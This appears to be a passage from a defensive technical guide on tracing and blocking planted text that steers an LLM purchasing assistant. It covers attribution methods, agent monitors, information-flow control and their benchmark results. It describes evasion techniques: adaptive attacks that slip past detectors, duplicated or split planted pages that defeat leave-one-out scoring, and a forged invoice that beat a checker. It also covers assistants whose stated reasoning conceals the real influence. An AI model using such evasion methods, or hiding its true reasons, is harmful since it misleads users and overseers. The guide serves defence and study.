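Training such a probe also takes many paired runs. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran more than 10,000 training questions with and without hints to learn which answers depended on the hints. To train a probe for its purchasing assistant, a company would first have to write many planted documents and measure their effects. The finished probe needs no second run, but it may miss kinds of influence that were absent from its training.

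### Comparing internal computation with written reasoning

Another method looks for a mismatch between what a model computes and what it writes, without needing to know what influenced the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called CIE-Scorer.

The program divides a chain of thought into sentences and picks a few important tokens in each, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. For these tokens, it traces which internal features contributed to the model's next prediction. The result is a *circuit*, a map of part of the computation. The program then builds two graphs with one node per sentence, one from the circuits and the other from the average activations of the written sentences. It treats a large distance between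 the graphs as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

On four sets of questions in logic, factual knowledge, mathematics and biology, CIE-Scorer classified 69% to 78% of chains of thought correctly. A language model that judged only the text classified 53% to 74% correctly. F1 scores usually fell by more than half when detectors were trained on mathematics and tested on another subject, or trained on another subject and tested on mathematics.

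The method needs full access to the model and a copy of parts of it, specially trained to make the internal features readable. Shen and colleagues tested it on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a processor with 80 GB of memory. An earlier circuit-based method ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

None of the test cases involved planted context, and the test provides little evidence about rationales that show no sign of unfaithfulness. People had labelled the chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful from visible signs, such as steps that only justify an answer already chosen. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with those labels, and people may have labelled a chain of thought as faithful when an influence was well hidden.

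If document 8 steers the assistant by making it give more weight to delivery times, even a perfect comparison of the assistant's computation with its written argument would miss the steering, because the two would match.

### Attackers who adapt

Defences with near-perfect scores on fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt their text to evade them. A published detection rate therefore applies only to the attacks in the test, and the detector may catch far fewer attacks from someone who knows about it. For example, *BASIS* (2026), which detects injections from attention, reports an AUROC of 1.000 in its main test with Qwen3-8B. How much that score shows depends on which attacks the test included and whether anyone tried to defeat the detector.

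Detectors did worse when researchers tested adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade them. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) built a filter for documents that attract unusual attention from the model, then designed attacks that avoid standing out. These attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time. On a set of coding tasks, attacks aimed at AgentWatcher's monitor succeeded 3% to 9% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for ordinary attacks. Wang and colleagues still consider strong adaptive attacks an unsolved problem, and Kale and Vishwanath did not test any.

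This problem affects the false-alarm rate less, because people who write honest documents don't change their wording to trigger a detector. A company can measure that rate on its own trusted documents and expect it to hold while those documents stay similar. It can't expect the same of the detection rate, so a text that passes may be harmless or may be unlike anything in the detector's tests.

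## Finding the responsible source by removing text and running again

When a buyer questions a recommendation, an investigator may have every document the assistant read but not know which ones influenced the recommendation. The removal test described above for checking citations can also help here, and it doesn't rely on the model's stated reasons. Researchers use *attribution* to mean an estimate of how much each piece of context contributed to an output.

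### Removing one source at a time

The simplest measure is *leave-one-out* influence:

$$\text{influence}_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all sources}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all but source } i)$$

A positive score means the source made the answer more likely, and a negative score means it made the answer less likely. In the invented removal results given earlier, the purchasing assistant recommended Cedar in 70 of 100 runs with all eight documents and in 10 of 100 without document 8. The influence of document 8 on that recommendation is therefore log 0.70 − log 0.10 = 1.95, using natural logarithms. The durability test scores 0.04 and the buyer's purchasing policy −0.23. An investigator should also look at the probabilities themselves, because a rise from 1% to 7% also scores 1.95.

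The scores depend on what the investigator counts as the answer. If the answer is the exact wording of the response, documents that supply quoted details will score highly, even if those details had little effect on the choice of supplier.

Scoring only the final sentence creates a different problem, because a model writes each sentence based on the ones before it. Suppose the investigator removes document 8 but keeps the assistant's arguments about delivery times. The assistant may still recommend Cedar 95% of the time (an invented figure), because those arguments already favor Cedar. Document 8 then scores close to zero, even if it led the assistant to write those arguments. This is the indirect effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured with exam hints.

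To include that effect, the investigator has to let the assistant reason again after each removal and then count its recommendations. This takes 900 runs: 100 with the full set of documents and 100 for each of the eight removals. Scoring a fixed answer takes only nine passes through the model.

### Estimating influence from random removals

Removing sources one by one becomes expensive when the context contains hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the influence of every source from a smaller number of random removals:

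1. They toss a virtual coin for each source to decide whether it stays in the context.
2. They calculate the probability that the model would give its original answer from the sources that remain.
3. They repeat this with other random selections and fit a simple formula to the results.

Let $v_i$ be 1 if source $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $p(v)$ be the resulting probability of the original answer. The formula is:

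$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which, unlike a probability, isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. Each weight $w_i$ is the estimated influence of one source, and $b$ is a constant. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This *sparse* model suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer.

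To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of each statement fell. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat several simpler methods, including leave-one-out, on three sets of tasks with two small models. When they planted an instruction that changed the model's response, ContextCite gave the source containing it the highest score more than 95% of the time. They did not test planted false evidence in this way, or examine whether the influence appeared in the model's stated reasons.

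ContextCite can also score a single sentence of an answer. When it does, it leaves everything the model wrote before that sentence unchanged, so it can miss an influence that acted through the earlier arguments.

### When either of two planted documents is enough

Suppose someone working for Cedar also plants document 9, a forum post that repeats the 7% failure rate. The assistant recommends Cedar in 70% of runs with document 8, document 9 or both, and in 10% with neither (invented figures). Removing just one of them leaves the rate at 70% because the other remains. Leave-one-out therefore gives both a score of zero, and an investigator who relied on it would clear both.

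The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this mistake. It adds the sources one at a time, records how much each addition changes the probability of the answer, and averages the changes over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ sources, $R$ is the set of sources already added, and $v(R)$ is the probability of the answer with only those sources. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in $R$ come before source $i$.

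If documents 1 to 7 stay in place, documents 8 and 9 can be added in only two orders. Whichever comes first raises the probability of Cedar from 10% to 70%, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each document contributes 30 percentage points, half of the total effect.

The reverse problem arises when an attacker splits a message between two documents. For example, one page might give a high failure rate for a part number, and another might list Birch as the supplier of that part. The table shows each document's score in both situations, as a share of the total effect.

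| Situation | Only this document added | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The assistant needs both | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value identifies the planted documents in both rows, and the other two columns show how the documents work together.

Additional copies dilute the scores further. If five planted documents are each enough on their own, each has a Shapley value of only one fifth. They are also harder to detect by random removal, because removing one document matters only if the other four are also gone, which happens in one selection in 16. All five are gone in one selection in 32, so 32 random removals would include only one such case on average. A method that sets small weights to zero could easily miss these documents.

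An investigator can avoid this by removing related documents together. When documents 8 and 9 are both removed, the share of runs in which the assistant recommends Cedar returns to 10%. A quick first test is to remove every document that an outsider could have written. If the conclusion changes, removing smaller groups can show which documents were responsible.

Software can form some of these groups. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) merges passages with nearly the same meaning before measuring influence, so that copies don't mask one another. But it probably wouldn't merge two pages that give different reasons to avoid Birch.

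### Reducing the cost

Eight documents can form 256 different combinations, which is manageable, but 50 documents can form more than a quadrillion. Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Even that is slow for a long context, since each order requires a pass through the model for every source.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by scoring groups of texts. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, it starts with eight groups of 25, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats. After about six rounds, each group contains a single text. It also averages only the largest changes that a group produces across the sampled orders, because a text may matter only when another text is already present.

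Wang and colleagues prove that this search finds all the responsible texts when the answer requires every one of them, or when any one is enough. The proof assumes that the Shapley values are exact and that the search looks for at least as many texts as are responsible. It also assumes that the answer never appears without them, but the purchasing assistant sometimes recommends Cedar anyway.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later program by some of the same researchers, needs far fewer passes. Like AgentWatcher, it uses attention weights. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so the program averages only the five highest weights in each text. Attention also spreads out when several planted texts support the same answer, so the program gives the model a random 40% of the texts, repeats this 30 times with different selections, and averages the scores.

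Both studies used the planted texts from *PoisonedRAG*. Each question came with 50 retrieved texts. The researchers had planted five texts in the collection, any one of which could generally produce the wrong answer. Each method had to name five texts. The table shows the results for one set of questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Method | Share of named texts that were planted | Seconds per answer |
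|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 74% | 0.9 |
| Giving the model each text alone | 87% | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 32.5 |
| Shapley value, estimated from sampled orders | 82% | 152.2 |
| ContextCite with 500 random removals | 83% | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 8.5 |

Leave-one-out did badly for the reason shown in the example with documents 8 and 9. Shapley and ContextCite took a long time partly because the researchers gave them enough runs to roughly match TracLLM's running time.

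Giving the model each text alone worked almost as well as TracLLM in about one eightieth of the time. One planted text was usually enough to produce the wrong answer, which helps explain this result. The shortcut would not suit the purchasing task, because document 8 contains no prices and the assistant could hardly compare suppliers from it alone. In a separate test where two planted texts worked only in combination, TracLLM and AttnTrace each named five texts, which included 91% to 99% of the planted ones.

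AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide. Wang and colleagues therefore had Llama-3.1-8B process the same context together with the answer from the model under attack. With three planted texts per question, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 42% of the time. When the researchers removed the five texts that AttnTrace had named, the rate fell to 4%, the same as without an attack. AttnTrace also took 36 seconds to find a hidden instruction in an 18,350-word paper that had received a glowing review from GPT-4o-mini.

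Attention is only an indirect sign of influence, however. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging attention weights worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. An investigator can use AttnTrace to shortlist texts, then confirm the shortlist by running the task again without them.

In the main tests of both programs, the answer was known to be wrong and the researchers had planted texts to find. Given an honest answer, the programs would still return five texts, because some texts always rank highest, so the percentages in the table don't measure false alarms. The studies also did not compare the influential texts with the reasons the models stated.

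### Checking an agent's next action

An agent can send messages or change files, so a check has to finish before it acts. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare how strongly the user's request and each untrusted passage drive a proposed action. Their program does this only for *privileged* actions, such as sending, writing or running code. It calculates leave-one-out influence for the request, $\Delta_U$, and for each passage, $\Delta_S$, and divides both by the length of the action's text. It flags a passage if:

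$$\Delta_S > \Delta_U - \tau$$

At the default setting of $\tau = 0$, the program flags any passage that has more influence than the request. Raising $\tau$ makes it flag more passages. A smaller model does the scoring because many commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities.

Another model then rewrites the flagged passages to remove instructions while keeping the facts. The program also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after the earliest flagged passage, and the agent chooses its action again. When Kim and colleagues left the old reasoning in place, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Planted text can keep steering a model through its earlier reasoning even after the text is gone.

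CausalArmor reduced attack success to nearly zero on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, with little loss of speed or usefulness. DoomArena is a harder test, with an attacker model that can read the agent's conversation with a customer and rewrite the shop's product catalogue accordingly. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor lowered attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 73.6% to 71.0% and made the agent take 38% longer.

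CausalArmor would probably miss document 8 even if the company treated recommendations as privileged actions. Without the user's request for a recommendation, the assistant would rarely recommend any supplier. If removing the request lowered the probability of recommending Cedar from 70% to 1% (an invented figure), the request would score 4.25, well above the 1.95 for document 8. Comparing these scores is a good way to detect an action the user never asked for, but here the user asked for a choice and an outsider influenced which supplier the assistant chose.

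ActGuard uses a comparison that suits this case better. It measures how much a passage favours the tool the agent chose over the tool it was expected to choose. A tester could compare suppliers in the same way. Suppose Birch gets all the recommendations that don't go to Cedar. Removing document 8 then divides Cedar's probability by seven and triples Birch's, so the document's score is log 7 + log 3 = 3.04. Removing the request would make both suppliers less likely by a similar factor, so its score would be close to zero.

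CausalArmor also removes passages one at a time, so it could miss two planted passages that are each enough to steer the model, because removing one leaves the other in place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several passages, but they argue that this is hard to do in ordinary language and report that CausalArmor withstood such attempts on AgentDojo.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, replay the agent's decision after each tool return. The replays differ in two respects:

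| User's request | Content from the tool |
|---|---|
| Original | Original |
| Replaced by a test question | Original |
| Replaced by a test question | Cleaned |
| Original | Cleaned |

The model checks whether the content tries to control the agent. If it does, the model must quote the passages responsible and name the action they call for. The program then cuts those passages to produce the cleaned version. During the replays, the agent proposes actions but doesn't carry them out.

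The program raises an alarm if cleaning the content both changes the action the agent was about to take and removes the action that the test question had exposed. It also checks for gradual changes over three successive tool returns and for planted actions that the agent takes up only later. After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned content, which preserves much of its usefulness. When the researchers instead stopped the agent at each alarm, the share of office tasks completed under attack fell from 92% to 55%.

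Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry and CausalArmor on a newer version of AgentDojo. These are the results for Qwen3-Max, the newest of their three models, with the attack figures averaged over three kinds of attack:

| Measure | No defence | CausalArmor | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 33.2% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 57.7% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 85.6% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
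| Harmless tasks in which the defence intervened | 0% | 66.0% | 4.1% |

CausalArmor does far worse here than in its own paper. The two studies used different models and attacks, and researchers testing a rival's method may not have found its best settings. A buyer should therefore test the defence on their own system rather than rely on either set of figures.

None of the 949 attacks on each model got past AgentSentry, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. With AgentSentry, harmless tasks took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens. The protection was weaker in longer tasks, where planted text had to pass through several steps or the agent's memory before it took effect. In those, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry interfered with 9 of 96 harmless tasks.

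Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks to evade AgentSentry. Two of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent also worked on one protected by AgentSentry. Both used a false fact that looked like ordinary data, such as the wrong address for a recipient. AgentSentry removes text meant to control the agent, but it can't check whether a plausible value is true. Document 8 would probably get through for the same reason.

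Both studies counted harmful actions and did not measure whether the agents' stated reasons mentioned the influence. Their success rates therefore do not show how well the methods detect a steered recommendation.

### Answering from each source separately

Another approach limits the influence of each source before anyone suspects an attack. The system answers the question several times, using only one retrieved passage each time, and then combines the answers. Tran and colleagues cite RobustRAG as an example and say it reduces the effect of a small number of malicious documents. They also mention ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a consistent majority among the documents and takes each source's reliability into account.

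The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Each planted passage controls only one vote, whatever it contains, so if the other passages give one answer a lead of $L$ votes over every other answer, fewer than $L$ planted passages provably can't change the winner.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, three of them planted. If all seven honest passages favour Birch, Birch wins by at least seven votes to three. If four favour Birch and three favour Alder, the planted passages could make Alder the winner by six votes to four. The guarantee therefore depends on both how many honest passages there are and how much they agree.

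If there are five planted passages and three honest ones, the planted answer wins the vote five to three. The PoisonedRAG experiments showed that this is a realistic danger. The system can't check from the votes alone whether the planted passages are in the minority. A large majority might even reassure a reader who doesn't know that one person wrote all the pages behind it.

A vote also ignores accurate pages when they are outnumbered, just as it ignores planted ones. If one page out of ten reports a genuine recall of Birch's valves and the others don't mention it, Birch still wins.

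Comparisons are also difficult to test because no single passage contains all the prices. The purchasing assistant could instead receive documents 1 to 7 in every run, plus one outside page at a time. If the outside pages were document 8 and four honest pages, the assistant would usually recommend Birch in four runs and Cedar in one. This works only if the buyer can trust documents 1 to 7, and it requires a separate run for every outside page.

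### Influence and illegitimate influence

Good evidence also changes answers, so a high influence score does not mean that a source's influence is improper. Birch's quotation, for example, has a very large influence on any recommendation of Birch, and it should, because it contains the price.

A text's score also doesn't depend on whether the text is honest. Suppose a testing laboratory had really found that 7% of Birch's valves fail within a year, and had published document 8 word for word. The assistant would switch to Cedar just as often, and every removal test would give the same result. The switch might then be good advice, and the assistant's fault would be leaving out its main reason.

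Some systems add a second check on the influential text. ActGuard uses another model to classify passages and removes only those it classifies as malicious. AttnTrace can also select passages for an existing filter. Wang and colleagues found that the DataSentinel filter flagged every clean document when given whole documents. Given only the three most influential passages, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed up to 21% of the attacks. However, these checks look for planted instructions, and document 8 contains only a claim about valves.

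Someone therefore has to judge the claim itself and whether its author should have influenced the decision. Reliability matters under the buyer's purchasing policy, so a failure rate is relevant evidence. But document 8 gives no test data, and nothing else the assistant read contains a failure rate for Birch. The trade magazine found Birch and Cedar equally durable, which is a reason to doubt the 7% but doesn't disprove it. The buyer can check the company's own records of returned valves, ask the guide's publisher how it obtained the figure, and give Birch a chance to respond.

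If the publisher has ties to Cedar, that would strengthen the case for steering, but it wouldn't prove that the figure is false. An independent author could also have made an honest mistake. The removal tests show that document 8 changed the recommendation, and the assistant didn't tell the buyer this in its answer. The buyer can therefore set the recommendation aside until someone confirms the failure rate, even if nobody ever finds out who wrote the page.

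## Recording where text came from and limiting what it may decide

Removing document 8 and rerunning the task shows that the document changed the recommendation, but not who wrote it or whether it should have influenced the result. A company can prepare for those questions by recording the provenance of every passage (where the text came from, who could have changed it and how it reached the model). It can also restrict which decisions outside text may determine.

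### What to record for each passage

The system should start the record when it fetches a passage, because a web page may change or disappear before anyone asks about it. These are useful fields, with invented entries for document 8.

| What to record | Document 8 |
|---|---|
| Origin | Web address and registered owner of the site |
| Author | "Valve Buyer's Guide", unverified |
| Time | Page dated 2 March, fetched on 3 September |
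| Who could edit it | The site's owner |
| Query that fetched it | "Birch pressure valve failure rate" |
| Processing | Text extracted, two of nine paragraphs kept, then summarised by a model |
| Fingerprint | A number computed from the page, which changes if the text does |

Another page may have prompted the query. If the assistant searched for Birch's failure rate only because a forum post had mentioned it, the post is part of the reason the assistant retrieved document 8.

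The processing history matters because a model's summary of document 8, once saved as a note in the company's own files, looks like the company's work. The record also has to stay with text that enters an assistant's memory, because that text can still influence the assistant weeks later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, found no benchmark for attacks that develop across sessions, so there is little evidence on how well defences handle them.

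W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a common vocabulary for such records. It describes entities (such as a page or a summary), activities (such as fetching or summarising) and the people, organisations or programs responsible. Links between them let a reader trace a recommendation back to every page used to produce it. The standard doesn't check whether the entries are true.

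Records of where text came from often go missing. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to train models and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for about 70% of them. The audit covered only training data, but a collection of documents for retrieval can lose information in a similar way when someone copies a file into it. A system should treat text without a record as being of unknown origin, even if it is in a trusted folder.

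### What a signature can establish

A publisher can sign a file with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed exactly this version. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, uses signatures to attach *content credentials* to a file. These credentials can list who made the file and how it was edited. The standard developed mainly around images, video and audio.

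Retrieval systems usually extract plain text from a file and cut it into passages, which discards the credentials, so the system has to check the signature when it fetches the file and save the result. A missing signature is weak evidence of anything, since most web pages don't have one.

If Birch signs its quotation, nobody can change the price without being noticed. But the owner of the buyer's guide can sign document 8 too, and the signature will be valid even though the 7% failure rate has no basis. Honest sources can also be wrong, and the outdated official guidance that misled models in earlier experiments could have had valid credentials.

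### Labels that follow the text

*Information-flow control* uses information about where text came from to decide what a program may do with it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, gives the reason for this approach: the survey points out that unsafe behaviour can come from a text's influence, not only from its content. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

1. Label every input as trusted or untrusted.
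2. Pass the label on to everything derived from that input. If a result has several sources, it takes the most restrictive label.
3. Check the labels before each tool call, then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

Write $T$ for trusted, $U$ for untrusted and $\sqcup$ for the operation that picks the more restrictive label. If a model derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

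A summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, however neutral it sounds. *SPA* (2026) points out that this prevents an attacker from using a model to rewrite planted text into something the system trusts. *SPA* applies the same rule to decisions. If untrusted text determines whether a step runs, that step inherits the text's restrictions.

The experiments above showed that marking text as a tool return doesn't stop it from influencing a model. But with information-flow control, an ordinary program enforces the labels and can refuse an action whatever the model concludes. Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

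The labels still have to be right. Microsoft and GitHub extended a server that gives agents access to code repositories. The extended server labels material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible default, but it would label an outsider's text as trusted if an employee had pasted it into a private repository.

### CaMeL and FIDES

A simple version of this scheme soon becomes unusable, because once a model has read an untrusted page, everything it writes counts as untrusted and the program blocks most of its useful actions. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the task, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the outside text. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing them.

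This protects the plan but not the values in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the planner will send the document there.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this problem. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block the email or ask the user first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that planted text can then change the value of a variable but can no longer instruct the planner. Their extension checks the whole plan before it runs, for example to rule out any payment whose recipient or amount depends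 on untrusted text. This check can reject some safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, introduces FIDES. FIDES hides only the untrusted parts of a tool return, and the planner can choose to read them but then loses access to some tools. The quarantined model can also give restricted answers, such as a yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may let the planner act on such an answer, because one bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

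Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the benchmark's four simulated applications.

| Agent | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without policy checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, by the researchers' own count. Both models are now old, and the test used one kind of attack, but the protection comes mainly from the policies, not the model.

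That count excludes attacks that change only what the assistant tells the user, such as making it praise a particular destination to a traveller. This kind of influence matters most for covert steering, but FIDES isn't designed to stop it, because its policies treat replies to the user as having no consequences. The text keeps its untrusted label, so an application could display a warning or block the reply. Costa and colleagues measured actions and completed tasks, and didn't examine the agents' stated reasons.

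Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the FIDES method was available to developers as part of the company's Agent Framework.

### Lost usefulness and spreading labels

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that agents complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo with defences like CaMeL and FIDES. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts a task as a failure if the protected agent needs a person's approval, but lets the unprotected agent act as though a person had approved everything.

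They therefore measured how many tasks agents could complete without any approvals. An ordinary agent would need one for every consequential action. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks, the same agent with labels completed 36%, and FIDES completed 50%. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, completed 59% because it knows the policies and takes them into account when planning.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to *endorse* a document, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But a buyer who endorses document 8 because it looks like a respectable guide removes the warning from everything the assistant derives from it. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that people would approve the right actions, so their results don't measure this risk.

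Labels can also spread too far. If a model reads ten documents and uses one, the cautious rule still gives its output the labels of all ten. *Sightline* (2026) calls this *label creep* and removes some of the unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced an output. In its tests, the method kept the labels in almost all attack cases, and no attack got past the integrity policy. But a wrong estimate could remove the label that document 8 should have left on the recommendation.

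*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce the loss of usefulness. For example, a company could let one agent read supplier websites and another place orders.

### Checking whether the evidence justifies an action

Some tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, the agent has to take the amount from the bill. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, present a program that allows this but checks the evidence for each action before releasing it:

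1. It builds a graph of which texts led to which actions, and which texts those actions returned.
2. A model divides each new text into parts and labels them benign or anomalous, depending on whether they fit the task and whether earlier evidence supports them.
3. Before the agent changes anything, the program traces each detail of the action, such as the recipient, to the parts that support it.
4. If a detail rests on an anomalous part, the program checks whether the benign parts alone would justify it.
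5. It also checks that the action stays within the user's request.

Suppose an attacker plants a note in the bill, requesting a second transfer as a service charge. The extra transfer uses the same tool as the legitimate payment, so a list of permitted tools would allow it. ARGUS can block it because no other evidence supports the charge.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks in tasks of this kind, with GPT-4o-mini as both the agent and the checker. The share of successful attacks fell from 28.8% to 3.8%. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, and ARGUS blocked at least one action in 7.5% of the harmless tasks. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, 5.9% succeeded. For attacks hidden in messages from one agent to another, the rate rose from 2.5% to 15%. ARGUS relies on models' judgments, so unlike FIDES it can't guarantee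 that a policy will hold.

One group of attacks supplied false evidence or criteria for choosing between options, much as document 8 does. At most 7.5% of these succeeded against ARGUS. But ARGUS checks only actions that change something, so it wouldn't check a recommendation that the assistant shows to the buyer. If the assistant placed the order itself, ARGUS would have to flag the failure rate as anomalous, which could be as hard for it as for a filter, especially since the task required the search that returned document 8. The study scored the agent's actions, not its stated reasons.

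A forged invoice defeated ARGUS in one of the rewritten attacks. The only account number available was the attacker's, so the evidence consistently supported paying it. Weng and colleagues recommend adding signed records, checks with the issuer and comparisons between records. These would help with an invoice, which has an identifiable issuer, but would help less with document 8, because its publisher may confirm that it wrote the whole text.

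### Advice that has to rest on untrusted text

In the purchasing example, only the delivery records and the purchasing policy come from the buyer. The suppliers wrote their own quotations, so any useful comparison has to rest partly on text from outsiders. The label on the recommendation is therefore:

$$\ell_{\text{recommendation}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_8 = U$$

The label would be the same without document 8, because the quotations are already untrusted. A sound recommendation of Birch and a steered recommendation of Cedar carry the same warning, so the warning doesn't help the buyer tell them apart.

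More detailed labels help a little. Costa and colleagues note that a label can list everyone who could have written a piece of data, and that anything derived from several sources combines their lists. Adding document 8 would then add the guide's publisher to the answer's list, showing that the publisher could have influenced the answer. But all 100 runs with document 8 would have the same list, including the 30 that didn't recommend Cedar, so the list can't show whether the publisher did influence a particular answer.

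Labels can still limit the damage. A policy can require that the supplier's bank details come from the buyer's own register and that a person approve every order, so document 8 can't cause a payment to an unknown account. But Cedar is a legitimate supplier with a genuine account, so the buyer could read the assistant's sensible reasons, approve the order and pay €35,000 too much even though every check worked.

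Restricting the length of answers doesn't solve this either. A choice among three suppliers carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, less than two yes-or-no answers. That leaves almost no room for an injected command, but whoever planted the text favoring Cedar needs only the word "Cedar". *SPA* can apply a policy to what the system displays, which FIDES in its standard form cannot do, but a strict policy would hide the recommendation and leave the buyer without advice.

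### Independent sources, human review and fixed rules

A company can require two independent origins for any claim that would change the ranking. Provenance records help apply this rule because they may reveal that two sites share an owner or that one page copied the other. The assistant would then compare the suppliers without document 8's failure rate and report it separately as unconfirmed.

It is easier to show from records that sources are connected than to prove that they aren't, because someone working for Cedar could register several sites under different names. A real safety problem may also appear in only one place at first, so the system should show the claim to the buyer instead of discarding it.

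The buyer could also review every recommendation labeled untrusted. To do so, the buyer would need to see the outside claims the assistant read, including those it didn't cite, and where they came from. But every supplier comparison would carry the label, and Willison warns, as do Kolluri and colleagues, that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them without thinking. The company could reserve careful review for recommendations that change when it reruns the task without pages from unverified publishers.

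Fixed criteria in ordinary code can protect the ranking itself. *Trident* (2026) uses a simple rule of this kind for payments: the program accepts an amount from an untrusted invoice only if it is below a cap. For the purchasing task, a model could extract a few values, and the code could accept each value only from a specified source:

| Value | Accepted only from |
|---|---|
| Price and delivery time | That supplier's quotation |
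| Share of late deliveries | The buyer's records |
| Certification | The certification register |

The code would exclude suppliers without the certificate and rank the rest by price, then by late deliveries, then by delivery time. Birch would win at €36. Document 8 couldn't change this result, because the code doesn't use the failure rate it gives. Cedar could change its own figures by making a different offer, but it couldn't change Birch's. The model should extract each value only from its permitted document, and the code should check that the number appears there, since a model can misread a quotation.

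This protection also makes the comparison less flexible. Under a strict rule, the company would choose a supplier that was one cent cheaper even if half its deliveries were late. It would also disregard a true report that 7% of Birch's valves fail. The company could add a field for failure rates and accept figures only from approved testing laboratories. An anonymous buyer's guide would then have no effect, but a mistake by an approved laboratory could still send the order to the wrong supplier.

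## Tracing the cause after a suspect answer

Suppose the buyer rereads the quotations after placing the order and wonders why the assistant chose a supplier that charges €7 more per valve. An investigator now has to find the cause from whatever the system saved at the time. The work goes in this order:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the whole prompt as the model received it, including the developer's instructions, every tool return and every saved memory. Record the model version and settings, and copy the memory store and the document collection.
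2. **Repeat the answer.** Run the task many times from the saved copy and count how often the same conclusion comes back.
3. **List every text that could have contributed**, whether or not the answer cites it.
4. **Narrow the list.** Rule out texts that never reached the model, then remove the rest in groups, starting with everything an outsider could have written.
5. **Confirm the cause.** Remove only the suspects, run the task again, and check that the conclusion changes.

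Preserving comes first because the natural reaction to a suspicious page or memory is to delete it, which also deletes the evidence.

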